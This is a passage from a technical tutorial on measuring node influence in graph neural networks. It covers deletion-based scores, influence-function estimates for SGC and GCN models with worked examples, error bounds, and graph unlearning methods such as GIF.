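A node's influence on its own prediction can be measured after training-only deletion, because the node returns for evaluation and the model can classify it without having trained on it. After full deletion, the node has no prediction to measure.

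### NORA and deletion with fixed weights

Deleting a node only at prediction time needs no retraining, but scoring every node this way still takes one run of the model per node. *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximation called NORA that scores all nodes after one forward and one backward pass.

Their aim is to model what would happen to a real network, such as the political leanings of Twitter users, if an account had never existed. Ideally they would train on the network as it would then have been, with the labels that other users would then have had. Nobody can observe that network. They could retrain on the smaller graph with the old labels or keep the original weights, and they keep the weights because they expect the learned patterns of message spreading to be fairly stable. The resulting score for node $r$ adds up the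 changes in all other nodes' predicted probabilities:

$$F(r) = \sum_{v \neq r} \big\| p_v(\hat\theta, G) - p_v(\hat\theta, G\setminus r) \big\|_1 .$$

This measures how much the node matters to the whole graph, not its influence on one query. Because it adds absolute values, it does not distinguish support for a prediction from opposition to it.

NORA separates the effect of deletion into three parts. The node's message to its neighbours disappears, the neighbours' averaging weights change because each neighbour has one fewer link, and the neighbours' altered vectors affect nodes further away. For the first part, NORA multiplies the node's vector at each layer by a gradient to estimate how far the output would move if that vector were set to zero. It calculates the second part from the numbers of links alone, and accounts for the third by repeating the calculation from the last layer back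 to the first.

Let $s$ be the sum of the predicted probability vectors of all nodes, $h_r^{(l)}$ the vector of node $r$ at layer $l$, and $d_r$ its number of links. Leaving out a factor that is close to 1 in large graphs, the approximation is

$$F(r) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \frac{d_r}{d_r+\beta}\,\Big\| \Big(s^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_r^{(l)}}\Big) \circ h_r^{(l)} \Big\|_p + k\,T_r .$$

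Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $p$ is usually 1, and $T_r$ estimates the change in averaging weights. The constants $\beta$ and $k$, and three more inside $T_r$, need tuning. One backward pass is enough because $s^\top\,\partial s/\partial h$ is the gradient of the single number $\frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2$, and backpropagation computes this gradient for all nodes and layers at once.

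Several steps in the derivation are rough. It assumes that removing a node shifts all other predictions towards or away from the same classes, and at one point it treats all nodes as having the same number of links and the same vectors. The scores still correlate well with direct deletion. For a GCN that classifies nodes, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.903 on Cora and 0.956 on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. A version that uses only the link counts reaches 0.869 and 0.952, so the gradients add little on ogbn-arxiv.

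Direct deletion on ogbn-arxiv took up to 41 hours, depending on the model, while NORA took less than a minute. This comparison excludes the time needed to tune NORA's constants. Li and colleagues tuned them on exact scores for 10% of the nodes, which would take about four hours to compute for the slowest model. For a single query, direct deletion is often fast enough, because with a GCN only nodes within $K+1$ steps of the query can have a non-zero score.

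*Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses NORA's node scores to estimate the influence of edges, in a procedure that makes a trained model forget some of its data. These scores show which nodes the model's current predictions depend on, but they do not measure how training on a node shifted the model's weights.

*Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) also deals with the graph at prediction time. It estimates how much the neighbours of test nodes contribute to accuracy when the test labels are unknown.

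### Influence as a Jacobian

Much of the literature on graph networks uses "influence" for something else: the sensitivity of one node's representation to another node's input features. The definition comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They take the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the query's final vector with respect to node $i$'s features, and add up the absolute values of its entries:

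$$I(q, i) = \sum_{a,b} \left| \frac{\partial h_{q,a}^{(K)}}{\partial h_{i,b}^{(0)}} \right| .$$

Dividing each score by the total over all nodes turns the scores into shares. Xu and colleagues prove that for a GCN with equal averaging, the expected shares match the probabilities of a $K$-step random walk from the query. The proof assumes that every path through the network is equally likely to be active.

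Xu and colleagues describe the measure as related to influence functions, but it involves no removal or retraining. For SGC's smoothed features, the Jacobian is $(S^K)_{qi}$ times the identity matrix, so the shares depend only on the graph. In the three-node example, the derivative of $z_q$ with respect to $i$'s feature is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 if $i$ loses its label or if its feature changes from 3 to 0, although either change would alter the effects of deletion.

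The Jacobian measure appears under several names. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called feature influence to select subgraphs that explain a fixed model's output. *RIM* (2021), a method for choosing which nodes to label, defines both a feature influence and a "label influence". Label influence is the derivative of one node's label, after labels have spread along the edges, with respect to another node's label. It does not measure how a label in the training loss changes the weights.

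### An unlabelled hub, a mislabelled leaf and a training neighbour

A paper with 99 citation links and no training label gets a label-removal score of zero for every query. Deleting the paper from the graph can still affect many nodes, though perhaps each only slightly. In a GCN, a neighbour with three links gives the paper's vector a weight of $1/\sqrt{100 \times 4} = 0.05$. When the paper is deleted, the neighbour's weight on its own vector rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which may matter more than the lost message. The Jacobian includes the 0.05 weight but not the change in the other weights.

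A hub can rank near the top of the whole graph because its small effects on many neighbours add up. In Li and colleagues' study, the ten highest-scoring papers in ogbn-arxiv include those that introduced the Adam optimiser and the ResNet image classifier. Hubs can also affect training. Antonelli and Bojchevski found that some unlabelled nodes had more influence than some training nodes, often when the unlabelled nodes had many links to training nodes of their own class.

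A mislabelled leaf, a training node with one link and a wrong label, is almost the reverse case. Its label can shift the weights in the wrong direction and so affect queries anywhere in the graph, while its features reach few nodes. Label removal measures this harm directly, and training-only deletion gives the same result if no other training node is nearby. Prediction-only deletion is a poor way to find such errors because it keeps the weights fixed and so doesn't use the label. For distant queries, its score is exactly zero. A search for wrong labels can also examine each training node's influence on its own prediction, which requires an intervention that keeps the node in the graph at prediction time.

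Node $i$ in the three-node example is both a training node and a neighbour of the query, so its parameter shift and propagation effect act on the same prediction. They do not simply add up. For the raw class scores of SGC, where $z_q$ and $z_q'$ are the query's smoothed features before and after deletion,

$$\text{full} = \text{training-only} + \text{prediction-only} + (z_q' - z_q)^\top(\hat\theta_{G\setminus i} - \hat\theta).$$

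The last term arises because the new weights act on the new features. In the example, the sum is $2.5 - 1.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Full deletion alone makes $i$ seem to matter little to the query, although the model learned a very different weight because of it and also relies on its feature at prediction time. For a training node this close to the query, the training-only and prediction-only effects are worth calculating separately, even when full deletion answers the user's question.

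## Estimating the effect of deleting a node in a linear graph model

To estimate the effect of deleting a node from an SGC model's training graph, Chen and colleagues treat the change to each affected training node as two re-weightings. One removes the node with its old smoothed features, and the other adds it back with its new ones. Applying the ordinary influence function to both gives an estimate of how deleting a labelled or unlabelled node from the training graph alone shifts the model's weights.

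### From a changed graph to changed training examples

SGC computes its smoothed features as $Z = S^K X$. Deleting node $i$ changes the matrix of averaging weights from $S$ to $S'$, so the smoothed features become $Z' = S'^K X$. Neither $S'$ nor $X$ contains learned weights, so $Z'$ can be computed exactly. For every node $j$ more than $K+1$ steps from $i$, the smoothed features stay the same, so $z'_j = z_j$.

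The labels stay the same, so for a training node $j$ near the deleted one, the loss term $\ell(z_j, y_j)$ becomes $\ell(z'_j, y_j)$, as if one training example had been replaced by another with the same label. Koh and Liang used the same kind of replacement to study small changes to training images. On a graph, one deletion can cause many such replacements at once.

Let $\mathbb{1}_i$ be 1 if node $i$ is a training node and 0 otherwise. If we keep the divisor $N$, the training loss after deletion is

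$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) - \frac{1}{N}\Big[\mathbb{1}_i\,\ell(z_i) - \sum_{j \neq i}\big(\ell(z'_j) - \ell(z_j)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the other training nodes, and the labels are left out to keep the formula short. The bracket now takes the place of a single example's loss in the earlier derivation. We multiply it by $\varepsilon$, differentiate the condition for a minimum at $\varepsilon = 0$, and follow the slope to $\varepsilon = -1/N$. This gives

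$$\hat\theta_{G\setminus i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{1}_i\nabla\ell(z_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla\ell(z'_j) - \nabla\ell(z_j)\big).$$

All the gradients use the original trained weights. In logistic regression, the new gradient for node $j$ is $z'_j(p'_j - y_j)^\top$, where $p'_j$ is the trained model's prediction for $j$ on the smaller graph. Computing it requires redoing the smoothing near the deleted node, but no retraining.

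If no other training node changes, the sum is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function. Multiplying the estimated shift by the gradient of a query's output gives an influence score, as before.

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach accounts for the parameter shift but not for changed message paths at prediction time. In a linear model, the effect of the changed paths is easy to calculate. One can estimate the effect of full deletion by applying the estimated new weights to the query's new smoothed features $z'_q$ instead of the old ones.

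### The sign and scale of the published formula

Chen and colleagues print the node formula as

$$-\mathbb{1}_i H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i) - H^{-1}\sum_{j}\big(\nabla\ell(z'_j) - \nabla\ell(z_j)\big).$$

Compared with the derivation above, the first term has the opposite sign and the factor $1/N$ is missing. We can check this with the earlier example of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, where only the first term applies because there is no graph. The printed term gives a rise of 6 in the mean when the 10 is removed, but the correct influence estimate is a fall of 1.5.

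The wrong sign appears to come from the paper's opening definition, where down-weighting an example has the minus sign that belongs to up-weighting. Chen and colleagues use the correct plus sign for removal in the proof of their lemma on exchanging examples. The main formula also wrongly includes the deleted node in its sum over training nodes, while the version in the proof leaves it out. Their estimates correlate strongly with the results of retraining, so the sign error probably did not affect their code. The missing $1/N$ would not affect a rank correlation.

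Two other papers support the corrected version. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) gave the same difference of gradients for SGC a few months earlier, with a plus sign on the removed node's gradient. It sums the losses instead of averaging them, which makes the Hessian $N$ times larger, so its formula needs no separate $1/N$. The formula also has an extra term, $\lambda\hat\theta$, because each training node's loss includes a share of the penalty. Heo and colleagues average the losses and include the $1/N$ in their formula for edges.

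### A path with three nodes

The formula can have the right slope and still give a poor estimate of the size of the change. Three nodes form a path, $a - b - c$, with features 2, 0 and 4. Nodes $a$ and $c$ have the training labels 1 and 4, and $b$ has no label. Each node averages its own feature with its neighbours' features once, with equal weights, so $z_a = 1$ and $z_c = 2$. The model predicts $wz$ with a single weight $w$, and training minimises half the squared error without a penalty. The best weight is

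$$w = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.8.$$

Without $b$, nodes $a$ and $c$ have no neighbours, and each keeps its own feature. Their smoothed features double to 2 and 4, and retraining gives

$$w = \frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 4}{2^2 + 4^2} = 0.9.$$

The weight therefore falls by 0.9. Node $b$ has a feature of zero, so its message added nothing to its neighbours' sums. It affected the weight only because its presence made each neighbour divide its sum by two instead of one.

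At $w = 1.8$, the gradients for $a$ and $c$ are 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel, as they must at a minimum. With the new features and the old weight they are $(3.6 - 1) \times 2 = 5.2$ and $(7.2 - 4) \times 4 = 12.8$, so $\Delta_b = -18$. The old Hessian is $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$ and the new one is $(4 + 16)/2 = 10$. Three estimates follow:

| Method | Calculation | Predicted change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label-removal influence | no loss term to remove | 0 |
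| Graph influence formula | $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2.5} \times (-18)$ | −3.6 |
| Newton step with the new Hessian | $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{10} \times (-18)$ | −0.9 |
| Retraining | | −0.9 |

Label-removal influence predicts no change because $b$ has no label to remove.

The graph formula gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size by a factor of four. It predicts a negative weight, $1.8 - 3.6 = -1.8$, although larger features go with larger labels both before and after deletion. The estimate is too large because the formula accounts for the new gradients but divides by the old curvature. Doubling the features quadruples the loss's curvature, so the same gradient moves the minimum only a quarter as far.

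The slope itself is correct. Suppose the old examples give way to the new ones gradually, with the new ones having a share $t$ of the weight. The best weight is then

$$w(t) = \frac{9 + 9t}{5 + 15t}.$$

At $t = 0$ this curve falls at a rate of 3.6, exactly as the formula predicts. But it flattens quickly, and half of the total fall happens by $t = 0.2$. The influence formula extends the initial slope to $t = 1$.

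The Newton step is exact because this loss is quadratic.

Removing $b$ from both training and prediction leaves the model's prediction for $a$ unchanged at $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, because the feature doubles and the weight halves. Removing $b$ only from training lowers the prediction for $a$ to 0.9.

### Deletion can raise or lower the curvature

For independent examples, influence functions usually underestimate the effect of removal because they do not account for the reduction in curvature that removal causes. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) reports this underestimation for many kinds of groups of training examples, but also constructs cases where it does not occur.

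In a graph, deletion can also raise the curvature, because it changes the remaining training nodes too. In the path, deletion raised the curvature from 2.5 to 10. In the earlier three-node example, with features 1, 3 and 2, deleting the middle node lowered it from 4 to 0.5. The graph formula predicts that the weight in that example will rise by 0.125, but it rises by 1. With a single weight and a quadratic loss, the ratio of the estimated change to the actual change equals the new curvature divided by the old, which is 4 for the path and 1/8 for the three-node example.

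Smoothing mixes each node's features with its neighbours', which often shortens the resulting vector when the neighbours differ. Deleting a dissimilar neighbour can therefore lengthen the remaining vectors and raise the curvature. With thousands of weights, the curvature can rise in some directions and fall in others, so the estimated shift may also point in the wrong direction.

Both examples are extreme because deletion substantially changes the features of every remaining training node. On Cora, deletion changes the features of only nearby training nodes, and the features of a paper with many other links change little. Still, no single correction factor would fix the estimates for every node.

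A Newton step corrects the curvature by replacing $H$ with $H'$, the Hessian of $L'$ at the old weights:

$$\hat\theta^{\mathrm{NS}}_{G\setminus i} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}(H')^{-1}\Delta_i.$$

Chien and colleagues use this version. Its drawback is that each removal needs a new inverse, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note for Newton steps in general, while the influence function reuses the same one. On a graph, the extra work depends on how many training nodes the deletion affects. For each affected node, the update subtracts the old curvature and adds the new, and on Cora each of these two changes spans at most six directions. If only a few training nodes change, one can correct the old inverse by solving a small system of equations instead of inverting a 10,031 × 10,031 matrix again.

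### The error bound

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for deleting an edge, then extend it to nodes. Let $M$ be the set of training nodes whose smoothed features change, $|M|$ their number, and $g$ the sum of the changes in their gradients. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest eigenvalue of any single training node's Hessian in the original model, and $\sigma'$ the same quantity in the retrained model. The constant $C$ limits how fast the Hessian can change as the weights move. Theorem 4.1 of their paper states that the error in the estimated weight shift is at most

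$$\frac{N^3 C\,\|g\|^2}{\big(N\lambda + (N-|M|)\sigma + |M|\sigma'\big)^3} + \frac{N\,\|g\|}{N\lambda + (N-|M|)\sigma + |M|\min(\sigma,\sigma')}.$$

For SGC on Cora, no single node contributes curvature in every direction, so $\sigma = \sigma' = 0$ and the bound becomes

$$\frac{C}{\lambda^3}\|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\|g\|.$$

The proof uses the Newton step as an intermediate point, as Koh and colleagues did for groups of independent examples. The first term bounds the distance between the retrained weights and the Newton step, and the second bounds the distance between the Newton step and the influence estimate.

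Chen and colleagues remark that the bound has no significant connection with the number of training nodes. But this is because their proof includes the factor $1/N$ in the Newton step and later drops it. We can restore it and repeat the argument. After deletion, the gradient at the old weights is $-\Delta_i/N$. The penalty guarantees curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so the Newton step is at most $\|\Delta_i\|/(N\lambda)$ long. The gradient left after the step is at most $C/2$ times the square of that length, and dividing it by $\lambda$ limits the remaining distance to the new minimum. The corrected bound is

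$$\|\text{error}\| \leq \frac{C}{2N^2\lambda^3}\|\Delta_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{N\lambda}\|\Delta_i\|.$$

It shrinks as the training set grows, provided that a deletion does not also affect more training nodes.

This version also covers nodes, because $\Delta_i$ includes the deleted node's own gradient. The paper's corollary for nodes instead adds two bounds, one for the changed neighbours and one for removing the deleted node's loss term. The corollary is hard to use as printed because its statement and proof define one of its quantities differently, and because its last two terms contain the deleted node's loss where the theorem would have its gradient.

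#### Regularisation

A stronger penalty makes both terms smaller. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the second term and multiplies the first by eight, if the gradients stay the same. Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of edges in Citeseer at several penalty strengths, and the rank correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining fell as the penalty weakened. However, increasing the penalty also changes the model, so the more accurate estimates apply to a different model, which may make worse predictions.

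#### The size of the representation change

The bound is also smaller when deletion changes the gradients less, which usually means that the smoothed features have changed less. Removing one link out of fifty, for example, barely changes a node's averaged features. On Citeseer, edges between nodes with many links had less influence than other edges, and their estimated effects were closer to the actual ones.

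The estimate can be less accurate for a node with many links, because deleting the node removes all of them at once. Chien and colleagues bound the gradient that remains after their Newton step, which would be zero if the step had reached the new minimum. For a deleted training node with $d$ links, their bound grows roughly with $K^2(2d+1)^2$. They then removed each training node in turn and confirmed that deleting nodes with more links left a larger gradient.

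#### How informative the bounds are

Chen and colleagues' bound does not guarantee that the influence estimate is better than assuming no change. Its second term, with $1/N$ restored, is also an upper limit on the actual change in the weights, so an estimate of zero for every node would satisfy the bound too. The bound can still be used to identify which conditions favour the influence estimate.

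One can sharpen the second term by comparing the two Hessians directly. Since $(H')^{-1} - H^{-1} = (H')^{-1}(H - H')H^{-1}$, the distance between the Newton step and the influence estimate is at most

$$\frac{\|H' - H\|}{N\lambda^2}\,\|\Delta_i\|.$$

This term is small relative to the earlier one when deletion changes the curvature by much less than $\lambda$. In the path example, the change in curvature causes the entire error, which is exactly $\left(\frac{1}{2.5} - \frac{1}{10}\right) \times \frac{18}{2} = 2.7$, the difference between 3.6 and 0.9.

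Chien and colleagues' worst-case bound can also be loose. For logistic regression with $\lambda = 0.01$, two smoothing steps, 140 training nodes and a deleted node with three links, the bound on the remaining gradient is about 2.4 million. Excluding the penalty, the gradients of the other 139 nodes add up to at most 139. In practice, Chien and colleagues use a tighter bound that they calculate from each Newton step after taking it.

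### Node, edge and feature removal in GIF

*GIF* (Graph Influence Function; Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to unlearning, which means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. This might be needed when a person invokes a legal right to have their data erased, or when a company finds that some of its training data is wrong or malicious. *GIF* describes Chen and colleagues' work as concurrent, with a similar formula for SGC.

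To include the effects of message passing, Wu, Yang and colleagues sort the nodes into three groups. A deleted node contributes its whole loss term to the change, an affected neighbour contributes its old loss minus its new loss, and all other nodes contribute nothing. With a summed loss $L_{\text{sum}}$ and Hessian $H_{\text{sum}}$, the weights shift by approximately

$$H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\,\Big[\sum_{\text{old terms}}\nabla\ell(z_j) - \sum_{\text{new terms}}\nabla\ell(z'_j)\Big].$$

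This is the formula derived above, written so that it covers three kinds of request:

| Removed | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Node | the node and training nodes within $K+1$ steps | the same, without the node |
| Edge | training nodes within $K$ steps of either end | the same nodes |
| Features of a node | the node and training nodes within $K$ steps | the same nodes |

Only nodes with training labels contribute terms. When GIF removes a node's features, the node keeps its label and links. Chien and colleagues' node feature unlearning also removes the node's label, so the results of the two methods are not directly comparable.

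The path example shows how different the three requests can be. All figures in the table except the smoothed features are changes in the weight $w$.

| Removed | $z_a$ | $z_c$ | Retraining | GIF | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of $b$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge $a$–$b$ | 2 | 2 | −0.55 | −0.88 | −0.55 |
| Edge $b$–$c$ | 1 | 4 | −0.80 | −2.72 | −0.80 |
| Node $b$ | 2 | 4 | −0.90 | −3.60 | −0.90 |

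Erasing $b$'s features has no effect because they were already zero, but deleting the node halves the weight. Asking a company to forget a user's profile is therefore different from asking it to forget their account and links too.

The two edge estimates add up exactly to the node estimate, because each edge affects a different training node and the formula adds the gradient changes. Deleting the edges separately actually lowers the weight by 0.55 and 0.80, a total of 1.35, but deleting both at once lowers it by only 0.90. GIF overestimates the effect by a factor ranging from 1.6 for the first edge to 4 for the node, so although it ranks all four removals correctly here, it misstates how much more one matters than another.

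For a one-layer GCN, which is the same as SGC with a single smoothing step, Wu, Yang and colleagues write out the shift for each class $c$ as

$$D_c^{-1}\big(E_c^{\text{removed}} + E_c^{\text{neighbours}}\big), \qquad D_c = \sum_j p_{j,c}(1-p_{j,c})\,z_j z_j^\top.$$

$p_{j,c}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for node $j$, and $D_c$ measures how strongly the rest of the training data limits changes to the weights. The other two terms come from the removed node and its affected neighbours, and they are larger when the model's predictions for those nodes are further from their labels. The formula treats each class separately, but with softmax, raising one class's probability lowers the others, so the true Hessian also has terms linking the classes. The expression therefore approximates the influence estimate and does not give the exact retrained weights.

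#### Does including the neighbours help?

Wu, Yang and colleagues tested GIF on four graph networks, including SGC. After they unlearned 5% of Cora's edges, the GCN had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.822, compared with 0.821 after retraining. SGC scored 0.813, compared with 0.824. But they recognise that similar accuracy is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything, since a method that left the weights unchanged might do just as well.

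They therefore added harmful edges between nodes of different classes, trained on the corrupted graph, and used each method to unlearn those edges. Accuracy should recover if the unlearning works. On Cora, GIF scored about 2% to 5% higher than the ordinary influence function for the GCN, and about 1% to 5% higher for SGC. This result supports including the neighbours' changes, but the test does not measure how close the weights came to those from retraining.

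These experiments used 90% of the nodes as the training graph. With so many labels, removing a node usually changes the loss at many neighbours. In the standard Cora split, removing a labelled paper changes the loss at fewer neighbours, so the ordinary influence function is more often sufficient.

GIF keeps the old Hessian, so it has the same curvature error as Chen and colleagues' formula. Its advantage is that it applies to any graph network with suitable derivatives. However, Wu, Yang and colleagues warn that the estimates become inaccurate in deep networks.

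Certified unlearning sets a stricter standard, requiring the updated model to be nearly indistinguishable, in a precise statistical sense, from a model retrained without the data. Chien and colleagues achieve this for SGC by adding a random term to the training loss, which hides the small error left by each Newton step. They keep a running total of the error bounds and retrain from scratch when it exceeds a limit. For least squares, no random term is necessary. When they removed 20% of Cora's nodes, their method was about four times as fast as retraining after every request and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%.

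Later work on SGC still uses the new Hessian. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) builds on the same Newton update to handle larger graphs, and *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) uses it to remove nodes, edges and features that make a model's predictions unfair.

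## When the graph network is not convex

The formulas for SGC estimate how the unique minimum of the training loss moves when the data change. The training loss of an ordinary GCN, which has a ReLU between two weight matrices, has no unique minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one. We therefore need to decide what influence scores for such a network should estimate before computing them.

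### Many minima, negative curvature and early stopping

Different weights can give a GCN exactly the same predictions. With 16 hidden units, there are 16! ways to renumber the units, about 21 trillion, without changing any output. Doubling the weights leading into a hidden unit and halving the weights leading out of it also leaves the outputs unchanged. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss is flat along this rescaling path, so the Hessian at a minimum has no inverse. Large networks also have minima that make different predictions, so "the weights trained without node $i$" can refer to many different models.

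A model with one weight per layer shows what this does to the influence formula. Suppose every training node has the smoothed feature 1 and the label 1, and the model predicts $uv$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv-1 \\ 2uv-1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair of weights with $uv = 1$ is a minimum. At $u = v = 1$ the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so $H$ has no inverse. If training stops early at $u = v = \frac{1}{2}$, the eigenvalues are $\frac{3}{4}$ and $-\frac{1}{4}$, and each node's gradient points in the direction of negative curvature. Dividing by this negative eigenvalue reverses the estimated shift, so the formula predicts that removing a node would improve the model's fit to that node, which it never predicts when the curvature is positive in every direction.

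Early stopping is normal practice. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN for at most 200 passes over the data and stopped sooner if the loss on the validation papers had not fallen for ten passes in a row.

### Early tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang reported accurate estimates for one small image network with 2,600 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the estimates were also accurate for other networks. To get reference values, they removed one training example and continued training from the trained weights.

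The smallest network tested classified iris flowers, and its Hessian could be computed exactly. When the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse. Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix (here 0.001), fixed this, but the correlation fell to 0.508. Wider and deeper networks also gave worse results. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

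On handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on which test image was queried. For LeNet, which has 44,000 weights, it was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss and 0.28 for an image with a typical loss. On small colour photographs, contrary to the general pattern, several deep networks did better without the penalty.

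For two test images from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues also doubted their reference values. When they trained the model for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one of the images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations may partly reflect poor reference values.

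### Five sources of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement comes from. They went from retraining to the influence formula in five steps, changing one thing at each step:

| Change | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights instead of the original random ones | warm-start gap |
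| Penalise movement away from the trained weights | proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise | non-convergence gap |
| Follow a straight line instead of solving the new problem exactly | linearisation error |
| Compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately | solver error |

Researchers removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured how far each change moved the model's outputs. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five differences (three gaps, plus the linearisation and solver errors) were small. For neural networks, the three gaps were the largest, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten passes over the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

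The estimates were therefore far from the result of retraining but close to the result of the third change in the table, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

### The proximal Bregman response function

Let $\theta_s$ be the weights at which training stopped, and let $o_j(\theta)$ be the class scores that the model gives training node $j$. For label removal, the PBRF is

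$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_j D_j\big(o_j(\theta),\, o_j(\theta_s)\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2,$$

with $\varepsilon = -1/N$ for removal, as before. (Bae and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ with the opposite sign.)

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training nodes close to what they were. $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new scores exceeds a straight-line prediction made from the old ones:

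$$D_j(o, o_s) = \ell_j(o) - \ell_j(o_s) - \nabla_o\ell_j(o_s)^\top(o - o_s).$$

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the old and new predictions. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The true label cancels out in both cases, so the effect is the same as training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels.

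The second term removes node $i$'s loss, so the model can fit that node less well. The third term keeps the weights close to $\theta_s$, with damping strength $\gamma$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the first and third terms are zero at $\theta_s$ and can't be negative, provided the loss is convex in the class scores. The trained weights therefore minimise this objective even if training stopped early.

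#### Deriving the damped Gauss-Newton formula

Let $J_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of node $j$'s class scores with respect to the weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j J_j(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla_o\ell_j(o_j(\theta)) - \nabla_o\ell_j(o_j(\theta_s))\big] + \varepsilon\nabla\ell_i(\theta) + \gamma(\theta - \theta_s) = 0.$$

We differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. By the product rule, one term contains the derivative of $J_j$, but it multiplies the square bracket, which is zero at $\theta_s$. This leaves

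$$B\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s), \qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j J_j^\top R_j J_j + \gamma I,$$

where $R_j$ holds the second derivatives of node $j$'s loss with respect to its class scores. Following the slope to $\varepsilon = -1/N$ gives

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta_s \approx \frac{1}{N}B^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s).$$

The sum in $B$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's curvature. The negative eigenvalues arise from that part. In SGC the class scores are linear in the weights, so the omitted part is zero and the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian of the average loss.

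*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped Gauss-Newton formula to adjust a model's internal activations. It stresses that the formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF, although researchers often describe the Gauss-Newton matrix as an approximation to the Hessian. The only approximation is the linear extrapolation from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/N$.

In the two-weight example, stopped at $u = v = \frac{1}{2}$, the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues $\frac{1}{2}$ and 0. The negative curvature is gone, but the matrix still can't be inverted without damping. The same is true on Cora, where the GCN has 23,040 weights but the 140 training papers contribute curvature in at most 840 directions. At least 22,200 directions therefore have no curvature except $\gamma$.

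#### An example with training stopped early

The PBRF and retraining can give opposite answers about the effect of removing a training point. This happens when the 3 is removed in the earlier task of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, if training starts at zero and stops at 2, halfway to the mean of 4.

| Comparison | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Full training without the 3, compared with the stopped model | +2.33 |
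| Full training without the 3, compared with full training on all four | +0.33 |
| PBRF without damping, compared with the stopped model | −0.33 |
| Influence formula for the PBRF | −0.25 |

The extra training causes most of the first change. The other results differ in sign because the 3 pulls the estimate up when it is 2 but pulls it down once it has passed 3. The formula's −0.25 differs from −0.33 only because of the point's leverage, as in the original example.

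#### Agreement with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for handwritten digits with three reference values. The table gives the Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
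| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, correlations as large as 0.4 can easily occur by chance, so most of the retraining figures are compatible with no relationship. The PBRF figures are far too high to be due to chance, but the ranking was less reliable for LeNet, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights gave similar results. Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two, called the warm-start gap, was among the largest gaps they measured. They note that earlier tests used strong penalties or trained to convergence, which makes the gaps smaller, and that people rarely train networks this way in practice.

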